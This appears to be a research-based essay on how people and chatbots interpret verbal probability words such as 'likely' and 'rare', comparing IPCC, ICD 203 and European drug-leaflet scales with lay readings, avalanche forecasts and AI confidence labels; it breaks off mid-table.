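Many organisations try to end the disagreement by defining the words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its authors a scale of seven phrases. *ICD 203*, a 2015 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires American intelligence analysts to choose between two sets of terms, one built on "likely" and the other on "probable". *C009 — ICD 203 Seven-Point Probability Scale* (2026) lists the numerical ranges for these terms, which the table shows alongside the IPCC's.

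| IPCC phrase | Range | ICD 203 phrase | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Over 99% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | Over 90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | Over 66% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

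The scales assign different words to the same probability. An event with an 85 percent chance is "very likely" to an intelligence analyst but only "likely" to a climate scientist. At 40 percent, the analyst would write "unlikely" and the climate scientist "about as likely as not". The IPCC's ranges also overlap, since "likely" covers anything over 66 percent and "very likely" covers anything over 90.

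An official definition can add to misunderstanding if readers don't know it. An analyst who puts the chance of a coup at 40 percent and follows the directive would call it "unlikely", but at least nine in ten of the people in Kucharski's quiz read that word as 30 percent or less. The British definition of "realistic possibility" is 40 to 50 percent, but the quiz's median reading is 60 percent.

Teigen points out that the scales assume there are only two possible outcomes. In a raffle with a hundred players and one ticket each, everyone has an even chance of winning, but that chance is 1 percent rather than 50. IPCC reports also repeatedly use "can" and "could", which have no official range. An intelligence practitioner who has written and edited thousands of assessments reports in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of them used the ICD 203 framework.

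### A table elsewhere or a range in the sentence

Researchers have tested whether readers understand the official meanings, and whether it helps to print a range beside each phrase, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The table shows how often readers' best estimates fell inside the official range in three experiments.

| Experiment | Readers | No range in the sentence | Range in the sentence |
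|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC sentences, Illinois | 223 | 47% | 59% |
| IPCC sentences, 25 samples worldwide | Almost 11,000 | 27% | 40% |
| US intelligence sentences | 924 | 59% | 82% |

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes the Illinois experiment, in which people read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. Participants gave their best estimate of the probability the report's authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values they thought the authors could have meant. One group saw only the sentences. Another also saw the official table and could reopen it at any time by clicking a button. Two more groups saw a range beside every phrase.

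The table alone helped only a little. Budescu and colleagues counted how often a person's entire range for a phrase fell within the official range. For the four main phrases, this happened 6 percent of the time without the table and 13.5 percent with it. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70 percent, though the IPCC defines it as more than 90 percent.

Printing the ranges in the sentences raised the median for "very likely" from 86 to 90 percent and lowered the median for "very unlikely" from 33 to 17 percent. It also narrowed people's own ranges, from 26 points to 16 for "very likely". Even so, 41 percent of best estimates fell outside the range printed in the sentence.

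The sentences, rather than the probability words, may have caused some of those errors. To get enough examples of "unlikely" and "very unlikely", Budescu and colleagues rewrote four sentences, and three of the rewritten versions contain a double negative. One calls it "very unlikely" that heat waves and other extremes "will not continue to become more frequent". A reader who misses the "not" might answer 10 percent for the wrong event, while a reader who works out that heat waves will become more frequent might answer 90. This could help explain why "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had the same median, 33 percent, when the text had no numbers.

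It may also explain why so many people got the order wrong. When the sentences had no numbers, 64 percent of participants gave estimates that reversed the official order of at least one pair of phrases, and 50 percent still did when numbers were included. So the agreement about order in quizzes doesn't always carry over to complicated sentences.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises the worldwide study, which used eight sentences in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the phrases as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Adding numerical ranges to the sentences helped most with the extreme phrases. The share of estimates inside the official range rose from 16 to 32 percent for "very unlikely" and from 19 to 37 percent for "very likely", but only from 37 to 43 percent for "unlikely" and from 38 to 48 percent for "likely". The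 ranges also brought readings in different languages closer together.

In that study, people who read sentences without ranges had a link to the official table but clicked it only one time in eight. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) reported this figure in *Verbal probabilities*, then tested whether a more convenient format would work better.

### Four ways to show the numbers

Wintle and colleagues took eight statements from US intelligence reports, two using each of the phrases "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". They randomly assigned 924 people, about half of them Australian, to see the statements in one of four formats. One group saw only the words, and another also had a link to the ICD 203 table. A third could see the numerical range by hovering over the phrase, and the fourth saw the range in brackets.

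As well as checking best estimates, Wintle and colleagues measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one:

percentage overlap = (lower of the two upper limits − higher of the two lower limits) / (higher upper limit − lower lower limit) × 100

If someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 percent and the official range is 5 to 20 percent, the ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, or 53 percent. The result is negative if the ranges don't touch.

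| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to table | 39% | 64% |
| Hover | 40% | 65% |
| Brackets | 66% | 82% |

The main problem with the link and hover formats was that many people didn't use them. Only 47 percent of the link group opened the table, and those who did opened it for an average of two of the eight statements. In the hover group, only 46 percent reported using the feature, even though the instructions mentioned it. Among people who used their feature at least once, the overlap rose to 44 percent for the link and 49 percent for hovering. This suggests that putting a chatbot's glossary of probability words behind a link would do little good.

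The overlap score penalizes interpretations narrower than the printed range, even reasonable ones. Someone who reads "very unlikely (5–20%)" as 10 to 12 percent scores only 13, while someone who copies the printed limits scores 100. An average of 66 therefore doesn't mean that a third of the message was lost. The share of best estimates inside the range is easier to interpret. Adding the range in brackets cut the share outside it from 41 percent to 18 percent.

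Those errors are much rarer than in the climate studies, partly because of the scale. Reading "very likely" as 85 percent fits the ICD 203 definition but not the IPCC's. The ICD 203 ranges also state both limits, whereas "greater than 66%" leaves some readers unsure where the range ends. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment by Harris and others in which people gave readings further from 50 percent when the text printed both limits.

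Two readers can both be within the official range and still disagree. If one reads "very likely" as 81 percent and another as 94 percent, both are right under ICD 203, though they are 13 points apart. Readers can also nearly agree when only one of them is right, as with readings of 89 and 91 percent under the IPCC's definition, which starts at 90. Wintle and colleagues also found that adding numbers in brackets substantially reduced the spread of best estimates, especially for "very unlikely" and "very likely".

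Readers still disagreed considerably, especially about negative phrases. Across the experiment, the standard deviation of best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Wintle and colleagues suggest that "likely" makes people think about the event happening, while "unlikely" draws attention to it not happening without saying so directly. But in Kucharski's quiz, where the phrases appeared on their own, the standard deviations for "likely" and "unlikely" were only a point apart. The extra disagreement may come from working out how a negative phrase changes the meaning of a sentence, rather than from the word itself. Either way, writers who want all readers to understand them the same way have some reason to prefer positive wording.

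People who were better with numbers gave ranges that matched the official ones more closely, but the correlation was modest (0.25). The experiments did not establish how well brackets work for people who struggle with percentages.

### Fitting the scale to the readers

An organisation can change the official meanings of its probability words to suit its readers, instead of teaching readers those meanings. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) developed methods for doing this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. For the climate phrases, they took the numbers that American participants in the worldwide study attached to each phrase in daily life, and set the boundaries to maximise agreement. They then checked the new scale against British and Australian participants' readings of the IPCC sentences. About 40 percent of the readings matched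 the new scale, compared with 26 percent for the official one.

This improves communication, provided that authors follow the new scale. If most people think "very likely" starts at around 80 percent, an author who means 82 percent can safely use it. But both comparisons used the same readings and changed only the scale, so people disagreed with one another just as much under the new scale as under the old one.

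Budescu recommends both setting boundaries that follow ordinary usage and putting a range beside every phrase. Authors could also narrow the range when the evidence allows, such as by writing "likely (65–75%)" when the standard range is 60–85%. The Illinois experiment suggests that readers would notice. Budescu and colleagues gave one group the IPCC's full ranges and another group ranges only 5 or 10 points wide. The average range people gave for "very likely" was 23 points wide in the first group and 11 in the second.

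### What a number leaves out

Teigen argues that probability words convey more than numbers, including a *direction*. They draw attention either to an event happening or to it not happening. For example, "there is a chance that she will win" draws attention to a win and "it is uncertain that she will win" to a loss, even if both speakers would bet at the same odds.

To find a phrase's direction, meaning whether it draws attention to reasons for or against an outcome, researchers ask people to complete a sentence such as "it is uncertain that she will win, because …". People usually mention her opponent's skill, but if the sentence starts with "there is a chance", they usually mention her own. The direction of a percentage is less clear. When the sentence gave a 30 percent chance of success, people gave reasons for success about half the time.

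Probability words can show whether a chance has risen or fallen. Speakers tend to call an event "probable" if its chance has risen from 30 to 60 percent, and "not certain" if it has fallen from 90 to 60. A reader who sees only "60 percent" doesn't learn which way the chance moved. Words can also seem clearer as advice. In one study that Teigen cites, people rated an investment forecast containing "unlikely" as clearer than one that gave a 25 percent chance.

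But a phrase's direction can also push people towards a decision the evidence doesn't support. In the migraine experiment, "some possibility" and "quite uncertain" led to very different recommendations, though people took both phrases to mean about the same probability.

Participants' recommendations differed less when they read words instead of a number. The chance that two random participants would make opposite recommendations was about 49 percent with a number alone and 44 percent with "quite uncertain". Nearly everyone who read "some possibility" recommended the treatment, and if "nearly everyone" means 95 percent, the chance was about 10 percent. This agreement came from the phrasing, since the patient's prospects were no better. People who see a one in three chance of relief may reasonably disagree about whether to try a treatment, depending on its cost and side effects, and wording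 that reduces this disagreement doesn't thereby help them understand the odds.

A writer who has advice can state it separately from the probability, as in "This helps about one patient in three, and I think it's worth trying." The reader can then reject the advice and keep the number. A writer can also give the number and add that the danger calls for preparation, if they fear, as Kent did, that "improbable" would make a grave danger sound negligible.

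The argument about direction therefore supports keeping the words, but gives little reason to leave out numbers. The experiments with climate and intelligence reports always showed the ranges beside a phrase, so they never tested numbers alone. Willems and colleagues recommend using a number instead of a phrase, or at least using both.

A probability word can influence people even when there is a number beside it. Teigen cites a study in which people read that a medical procedure caused complications in 2 of 1,000 patients. They rated the complications as worse when the text called this a "high risk" than when it called it a "low risk". So a chatbot that adds percentages to its answers still has to choose its words carefully.

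A range can be as wide as the writer's uncertainty, which largely answers another common objection, that numbers look more exact than the evidence behind them. Habit may be a bigger obstacle. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that tried adding numbers to its forecasts from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Its members resisted at first, partly because they feared readers would think the numbers came from a scientific calculation. They later got used to the practice and paid more attention to the judgments they were making.

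## Risk statements: official terms, lay readings and percentages

If trials of the drug in the liver example found liver damage in 2 of every 1,000 patients, the official European term for that frequency would be "uncommon". The European Commission defines five such terms in its guideline for drug companies, and the upper limit falls by a factor of ten with each step down the list.

The guideline covers the technical document that doctors and pharmacists read. For the leaflet in the box, the European Medicines Agency's *QRD annotated template* recommends a frequency word followed by a number, such as "Uncommon: may affect up to 1 in 100 people". The agency leaves out the lower limit because patients in user tests had trouble with phrases like "affects more than 1 in 100 but less than 1 in 10". But a patient who reads "up to 1 in 100" as the actual rate will think the risk of liver damage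 is five times what the trials found.

Patients often get verbal descriptions of risk without numbers. In one survey, family doctors used numbers or charts to describe the risk of heart disease in only 27% of visits. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021) report that survey in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* and review 33 studies of laypeople, which covered 145 terms. The table compares their results for four of the official terms with the official definitions.

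| Term | Official range | Average lay reading | Lowest and highest study averages | Individual readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 60% | 39–72% | 5–100% |
| Common | 1–10% | 59% | 34–71% | 10–100% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 18% | 13–23% | 0–90% |
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10% | 7–21% | 0–80% |

The average for "unlikely" was also 18 percent, so a chatbot that replaced "unlikely" with the official term would hardly change what patients understand.

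### Spread and shared error

The table shows two separate problems. People disagree so much that one person's estimate for "rare" can be higher than another's for "common", and most of them overestimate the risk. Even if everyone agreed that "rare" meant 10 percent, they would all still overestimate the risk at least a hundredfold.

For a side effect with a known rate, the two problems add up neatly:

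average squared error = variance of the readings + (average reading − true rate)²

If a "common" side effect affects 5 percent of patients, the average reading of 58.7 percent is 53.7 points too high, and the square of that error is 2,884. Readings between 0 and 100 with that average can't have a variance above 2,424 (58.7 × 41.3), which they would reach only if everyone wrote either 0 or 100. So the shared error must account for more than half of the total mean squared error, however much readers disagree.

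For "rare", the spread between readers may matter more than the error they share. The average reading is about 10 percentage points too high, so the squared shared error is about 100, and the variance would exceed that if the standard deviation were above 10 points. "Highly unlikely", which had a similar average in Kucharski's quiz, had a standard deviation of 12.4. The shared error is still very large as a ratio, since the average reading is about a hundred times too high.

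A regulator could remove the shared error by redefining the words to match ordinary usage, as Ho and colleagues did for the climate scale. But if "rare" officially meant 10 percent, leaflets would need another word for 1 in 1,000, and there may be no word that patients take to mean a risk that low.

In two of the reviewed studies, with 1,053 participants in total, an average of 70% of readings fell outside the official range. Errors were more frequent for the rarer categories, partly because "very common" covers everything from 10% up, so readings of 20% and 90% both count as correct.

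Severity made little difference. On average, readers put the chance of a "rare" side effect at 10 percent when it was severe and 14 percent when it was mild, the opposite of the pattern that the experiment on deafness and insomnia might suggest. They may have assumed that severe side effects are rarer.

The readings may be so high because patients treat the terms as steps spread over the whole scale from 0 to 100, when the official steps are all crowded near the bottom. Some support for this comes from *Risk communication in clinical trials*, in which patients did the task in reverse, choosing one of the five official terms for a given frequency. About half chose the correct term for 1 in 5, and about half did for 1 in 40. Only 24% chose the correct term, "rare", for 1 in 4,000, and the most popular choice, at 34%, was "uncommon".

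That is an error of one step, or a factor of ten, much smaller than the error patients make when they translate "rare" into a percentage. The response scale probably accounts for some of the difference, since many scales don't allow answers such as 0.05 percent.

### Numbers with and without the words

Medical researchers have also tested numbers without the words. *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients* (2002) reports four early studies with more than 750 people, in which those who read the official words grossly overestimated the risk. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work, including a study of 120 patients who took statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Patients who read "common" estimated the risk at 34.2% on average, compared with 8.1% for those who read the equivalent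 number. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%.

Even 2.1% is at least twenty times too high, but a few confused people could raise the average that much. If 98 of 100 patients wrote 0.1% and the other two wrote 100%, the average would be 2.1%. So the gap between 18.0% and 2.1% is better evidence of the word's effect than the 18.0% alone.

Putting a word next to a number seems to pull estimates back up. Yang and colleagues describe a 339-person trial in which combining the two raised estimates for every side effect of the cancer drug paclitaxel that the researchers asked about, four of them significantly. This is compatible with the benefit that Wintle and colleagues found from ranges in brackets, because a number can improve on a word alone even if the word makes the number look larger.

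The words also affect decisions. *Words or numbers?*, a meta-analysis, pools seven comparisons with 532 observations and finds that verbal descriptions of side effects influenced whether people would take a drug more than numbers did.

People can still disagree about a risk when they are given the number. *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples’ side‐effect* reports a survey of 1,003 adults in England, who saw the recommended combinations of words and numbers and said how likely they were to get each side effect themselves. For "common" side effects, 45% answered "likely" or "very likely", though the term covers at most 1 person in 10. For "uncommon" side effects, 8.1% gave one of those answers.

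Some of those participants may have understood the leaflet but thought they were unusually prone to side effects. Others may use "likely" for a 10 percent chance of something unpleasant. When a question's answer options are probability words, participants may interpret the options differently, which adds the same kind of disagreement the question is meant to measure.

Andreadis and colleagues found that in 10 of 12 samples, most people preferred numbers, either alone or with words. Yet doctors sometimes avoid numbers because they think patients dislike them.

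### Avalanche forecasters and "likely"

In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025) found that even the professionals who write Scotland's avalanche forecasts disagreed widely about what their own terms mean. The researchers asked 19 of the country's 24 active forecasters, and 112 skiers, climbers and other users of the forecasts, how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche if triggering was "possible", "likely" or "very likely".

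| Phrase | Forecasters' average | Forecasters' range | Users' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 23 | 2–50 | 28 |
| Likely | 48 | 8–64 | 50 |
| Very likely | 72 | 28–90 | 72 |

Ten of the 19 forecasters took "likely" to mean 50 slopes in 100 or fewer. The averages for forecasters and users are so close that a researcher who compared only those would conclude that the warnings work well. But a forecaster who means 8 slopes in 100 may be writing for a skier who takes the warning to mean 20 or 80.

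The question format is part of the explanation. The forecasters answered only with a number of slopes, while some users answered with a percentage chance or a degree of certainty instead. "Likely" averaged 59 across all three formats, which implies an average of about 64 in the two that didn't ask about slopes. Asking about slopes therefore lowered the readings by roughly 14 points.

Knowledge of avalanches may also have lowered their numbers. The official scale uses "triggering is likely" to describe its second-highest danger level, but Ebert and colleagues cite an estimate that the actual chance of triggering a slide at that level is at most 10 percent. The forecaster who wrote 8 may have been closest to the real rate, despite looking like an outlier.

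The five avalanche danger levels have the same problem as the five drug terms. Avalanche scientists intend the danger to rise exponentially from level to level, but users' average estimates of the chance of triggering an avalanche rose almost linearly, at 9, 24, 46, 66 and 84 percent. Only about one user in ten and one forecaster in five gave numbers that rose by a larger amount at every step. Readers of such a scale can agree on the order of the levels and still badly underestimate how much the danger increases from one to the next.

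### Asking a chatbot what "rare" means

Patients who are unsure about a leaflet can ask a chatbot to explain it. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, tested this in March 2025 with four models, since replaced by newer ones. They asked each model 800 questions, written as a patient might write them and covering ten terms. Some questions concerned severe conditions, and some were worded to sound anxious.

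They first counted how often a model failed to give any number. Then they ran a second experiment with an instruction that required a single probability. The table shows the numbers from calmly worded questions about mild conditions.

| Model | Answers without a number | "Rare" | "Common" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 93.5% | 4.9% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 93.0% | 6.0% | 65.5% |
| Grok 2.0 | 76.1% | 1.6% | 24.5% |
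| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.9% | 4.2% | 16.5% |

Three of the four models usually explained a vague word with other words. The odds of an answer without a number were 4.6 times as high when the question was worded anxiously and 3.3 times as high when the condition was severe. The people with the most reason to want a number were therefore the least likely to get one, although anxious questions also got longer and slightly more readable answers.

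Jackson and colleagues conclude that the models' numbers were closer to lay readings than to the official definitions. That is true of Gemini's figure for "common", which was even higher than the lay average of 59 percent, but not of Claude's, which was 6.5 points above the official limit and 42 points below the lay average. For "rare", the models' average of 4.2 percent is slightly nearer to the official limit of 0.1 percent in percentage points. As a ratio, it is nearer to the lay average, because it is 42 times the official limit and less than half the lay average.

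Every model overestimated both terms by the official standard, and their estimates differed. If two patients with the same leaflet asked different chatbots what "common" means, one could get the answer 1 person in 6 and the other 2 in 3. If both used Gemini, their answers would probably agree, and both would be far too high.

The number also changed significantly with anxious wording or the severity of the patient's condition in 33 of the 40 combinations of model and term. A more severe condition might reasonably change the estimate, but a patient's anxiety doesn't affect what a regulator means by "common".

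### Choosing a word for a known probability

Chatbots also have to translate in the other direction, from a probability to words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models the output of an imaginary prediction system. Each prediction consisted of 100 values scattered around a probability, which ranged from 5 to 95 percent in steps of ten. The models chose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The subjects included cancer, floods and restaurant recommendations.

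*Consistency* is the share of repeated answers, compared in pairs, that were identical. *Calibration* has an unusual meaning in this study. It measures whether a model used stronger words for higher probabilities:

calibration = (pairs in the right order / all pairs) × log(number of phrases used) / log(7)

Each pair is two predictions with different phrases. A pair is in the right order if, for example, the model uses "unlikely" for a 25 percent chance and "likely" for a 65 percent chance. Pairs with equal probabilities count as half. The second factor penalises a model that uses only a few phrases.

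| Model | Consistency | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Llama3 8B | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Olmo3 7B | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.96 | 0.18 |

DeepSeek R1 7B nearly always repeated its choice, but its calibration score was the same as random guessing between two phrases would produce. A model that always answered "likely" would be perfectly consistent and score zero on calibration. Most of the weak performers are small models, and GPT-5.4, the only large commercial model in the test, did far better than the rest.

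The calibration scores can mislead because the formula gives higher scores for more varied phrasing, even when the variety is wrong. None of the test probabilities was extreme enough to count as "exceptionally unlikely" or "virtually certain" on the climate panel's scale. A model that followed the scale exactly would therefore use only five of the seven phrases and score log 5 / log 7, or 0.83, which is lower than GPT-5.4's score.

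Cerda-Mardini and colleagues therefore also compared the models' phrases with published numerical ranges. GPT-5.4's choices averaged 8 percentage points from the middle of the range, while most other models' choices averaged 24 to 41. This comparison supports the main result without relying on the penalty.

The models did worse when they had to describe how uncertain a prediction was, meaning how widely the 100 values were scattered. GPT-5.4 again gave identical answers every time, but its calibration was only 0.37. All the models kept to moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". Giving them the summary figures directly didn't help, so they seem to have trouble choosing the words.

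People can read the same word differently even when it is used consistently. The experiment also included no probabilities below 5 percent, where most of the official side-effect bands lie.

### Thirty percent of what?

Numbers avoid these problems with words, but readers still have to work out what a percentage refers to. In the rain study by Gigerenzer and colleagues, participants chose whether the chance of rain meant a percentage of days like tomorrow, of the time tomorrow or of the region. Only the first reading allows for tomorrow to be dry everywhere.

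| City | Participants | Rain percentages in the mass media | Most common reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 103 | Since 1965 | Days |
| Amsterdam | 117 | Since 1975 | Time |
| Berlin | 219 | Since the late 1980s | Time |
| Milan | 203 | Only online | Time |
| Athens | 108 | None | Time |

Two thirds of New Yorkers chose days and about a quarter chose time. If the remaining twelfth chose region, the entropy of their answers was 1.19 bits, and two random New Yorkers had a 49 percent chance of disagreeing. In Athens, the answers were spread fairly evenly across the three options. A perfectly even split would give 1.58 bits and a 67 percent chance of disagreement. In the four European cities, only a fifth to a third of participants chose days, and people there most often called it the least appropriate option.

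People who had lived with rain percentages for more of their lives were somewhat more likely to choose the "days" interpretation, but the correlation was only 0.2, and Amsterdam did no better than cities with much less exposure. The Dutch weather institute's website may have added to the confusion by pairing chances of 30 to 70 percent with both "possible" and "in some places".

When participants explained the forecast in their own words, some gave interpretations that weren't on the list. Several thought 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain. A woman in Berlin thought 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

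The answer options that researchers offer also affect how much disagreement they find. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a 1980 study of 79 people in Oregon, mostly students, in which only 3% took the percentage to mean time and 3% took it to mean area. The study's other two options were a 30 percent chance of rain at any one point in the area, which 39% chose, and a 30 percent chance of rain somewhere in the area, which 56% chose. Americans still confused the percentage with time and area decades later, according to the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009).

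The forecast doesn't specify a *reference class*, the set of cases that the percentage refers to. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest adding that it will rain in 3 out of 10 cases when meteorologists make this prediction, and that the percentage doesn't refer to how long, where or how much it will rain. The reference class is also missing when a chatbot states its confidence as a percentage. In the liver answer, the writer could say that the risk applies to patients who take the drug, and preferably for how long, since a risk over one month may be much smaller than a risk over ten years.

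### Frequencies and relative risks

A *natural frequency* gives a risk as a count out of a reference class, such as "2 of every 1,000 patients". *Perceived risk of medicine side effects* reports two experiments with 148 and 137 users of a cancer information website. In both, people estimated the risk as highest when it was described in words. The paper also found some evidence that people were more accurate with frequencies than with percentages.

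Frequencies also make some calculations easier. Suppose 1 percent of people have a disease, and a test detects 90 percent of cases but also gives a positive result to 9 percent of healthy people. In frequencies, 10 people in 1,000 have the disease and 9 of them test positive, as do about 89 of the 990 healthy people. Only 9 of the roughly 98 positive results are real cases, though many readers would guess that someone who tests positive probably has the disease. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a review of how doctors communicate the risk of broken bones, cites research in which physicians did much better on such problems when given natural frequencies.

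But people can still misread frequencies. They may focus on the first number and neglect the second, so that "10 out of 100" seems different from "1 out of 10". In an experiment in *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, frequencies made side effects seem more likely than percentages did in three of four scenarios. Participants also rated their own risk higher than the figure they had just read.

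A frequency can also be worded negatively, as the number of people affected, or positively, as the number not affected. Yang and colleagues describe a trial in which everyone took a placebo. Among participants who read the usual wording about side effects, 54.5% attributed symptoms to the tablet, compared with 39.2% of those who read the positive wording.

*Relative risks* leave readers even more to fill in, because they give the change in risk without the starting risk. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives the example of breast cancer screening that "reduces the risk of dying from breast cancer by 25%". In absolute terms, this is 1 fewer death per 1,000 women, which implies a fall from 4 deaths to 3.

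To work out the benefit, a reader has to supply the missing number:

absolute reduction = relative reduction × starting risk

*Communicating study results to our patients* discusses an operation for a broken collarbone that lowers by 79% the risk that the bone will fail to heal. A patient who assumes that half of such fractures fail to heal without surgery will expect the operation to lower their risk by about 40 percentage points, while a patient who assumes 5% will expect about 4. Their estimates of the benefit differ tenfold even though they agree on what "79%" means.

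In the study behind the example, surgeons had to operate on nine people to prevent one fracture from failing to heal. That is an absolute reduction of about 11 percentage points, from roughly 14 percent to 3 percent. "Surgery lowers the number of fractures that fail to heal from 14 in 100 to 3 in 100" gives both patients the same starting point. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2009) reports a randomised trial of several ways to present the benefit of statins, and likewise suggests that natural frequencies are probably the best choice.

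## Whole AI answers and confidence labels

A patient who asks a chatbot about a new drug usually gets more than one sentence. The answer may open with "I'm not certain, but", describe several side effects and link to three web pages. Some chatbot designs also put a label such as "85% confident" underneath. Readers have to combine all this with what they already think of AI to form one overall impression, so two people who interpret every word the same way can still come away with different impressions.

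Most experiments on whole answers compare the average reactions of groups who saw different versions. They provide less information about how much readers of the same version disagree, though the published figures sometimes allow an estimate.

### Eighty-five percent of what?

Warren, Eser and colleagues (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026) interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. They saw mock-ups of a chatbot that answered a question about a medicine's side effects and labelled its confidence, for example as "high" or "85%". All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "confident" meant. Here is how four of their definitions would apply to an answer that makes ten claims.

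| What "85% confident" means to the reader | What the reader expects |
|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is right | An 85 percent chance that all ten claims are true |
| The share of the answer that is accurate | One or two false claims |
| How closely the answer follows its source | Claims that mostly match the source, which may itself be wrong |
| The chatbot has already checked the answer | No need to look anything up |

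Suppose an answer labeled 85 percent confident makes ten claims, each equally likely to be wrong and independent of the others. If a reader takes the label as the chance that all ten are true, each claim has about a 98.4 percent chance of being true, and the reader should expect 0.16 false claims on average. A reader who takes the label as the share of claims that are true should expect 1.5, about nine times as many. A reader who thinks the chatbot has already checked the claims may not look for errors at all.

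These definitions come only from the eight interviews. Warren and colleagues also ran a survey and an experiment, but didn't ask people what confidence meant in either. Eight people are too few to show how common each definition is, or to be sure of finding them all. A definition held by one user in ten has a 43 percent chance of not coming up in eight interviews. Researchers could offer the definitions as options in a larger survey, as Gigerenzer and Galesic did for the "30-50% chance". They should probably ask each person more than once, because several interviewees switched definitions during the interview.

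The interviewees also disagreed about how many sources an answer needs. One thought one credible source was enough, and another wanted at least ten good ones. One said a link made it seem as if the chatbot had done research, so a link can make an answer more convincing to people who never open it.

In the survey of 1,000 American AI users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice, compared with 42% for role-playing and entertainment. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways to check an answer. Many people who see a confidence label may therefore have little experience interpreting one.

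### Sixty screenshots

In the experiment, 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot's answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. Some screenshots had no indicator, some had source icons, and the rest showed high or low confidence in one of four formats, including percentages (85% or 30%) and wording within the answer. About 86 people saw each of the 60 different screenshots.

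People rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5, and rated their trust again after learning whether the answer was right. The table gives the differences between groups in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| High or low confidence | Accuracy | 0.17 |
| Right or wrong answer | Accuracy | 0.16 |
| Source icons or a confidence percentage | Trust | 0.16 |
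| "High" or "low" label or a confidence percentage | Trust | 0.13 |
| Right or wrong answer, after people learned which | Trust | 1.94 |

The confidence indicators had very little effect. People rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence 3.77 on average, compared with 3.62 for low confidence. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, a random person who saw high confidence would give a higher rating than a random person who saw low confidence only about 55 percent of the time. Once people knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer significantly affected their trust.

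The low-confidence average is above the middle of the scale, even though some of those readers saw "30%" under the answer. Readers may have judged the answer mainly by its text, which was fluent and detailed whether or not it was right. Some of the text also conflicted with the confidence label, since even the high-confidence answer about the drug included advice to consult a healthcare professional. The ratings had no consequences for participants, so they had less reason to study the indicator than a patient would.

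Warren and colleagues report standard deviations for large groups of readers but not for each screenshot, yet their figures show that readers of the same screenshot must have disagreed a lot. The accuracy ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.9 on a five-point scale. The topic, the correctness of the answer, and the level and format of confidence together explain only about 2 percent of the variance, so nearly all the rest must come from differences among people who saw the same screenshot. Two such people would typically differ by about one point.

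The level of confidence made little difference to this spread, which was 0.90 for high confidence and 0.92 for low. Correctness mattered more, with a standard deviation of 0.85 for right answers and 0.97 for wrong ones, so the variance was about 30 percent higher for wrong answers. Some readers probably spotted the mistakes while others didn't. The physics question had the widest spread of the three topics and was the easiest to check. Anyone who remembers that acceleration is force divided by mass can see that 4 newtons and 2 kilograms don't give 8.

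These accuracy ratings also reflect what readers already knew about plants, physics and medicine.

### Hedges that affect other messages

In the puzzle experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration*, people rated the AI player's messages and said whether they would accept each move. The AI chose the right piece only about 36% of the time.

| Messages | Apparent confidence | Perceived correctness | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
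|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 85.5 | 77.6 | 79% | 78% |
| Detailed | 85.7 | 67.3 | 79% | 57% |
| Detailed, with hedges placed by the researchers | 58.5 | 56.1 | 74% | 36% |
| Detailed, with hedges placed by the model's uncertainty | 56.6 | 61.5 | 60% | 50% |

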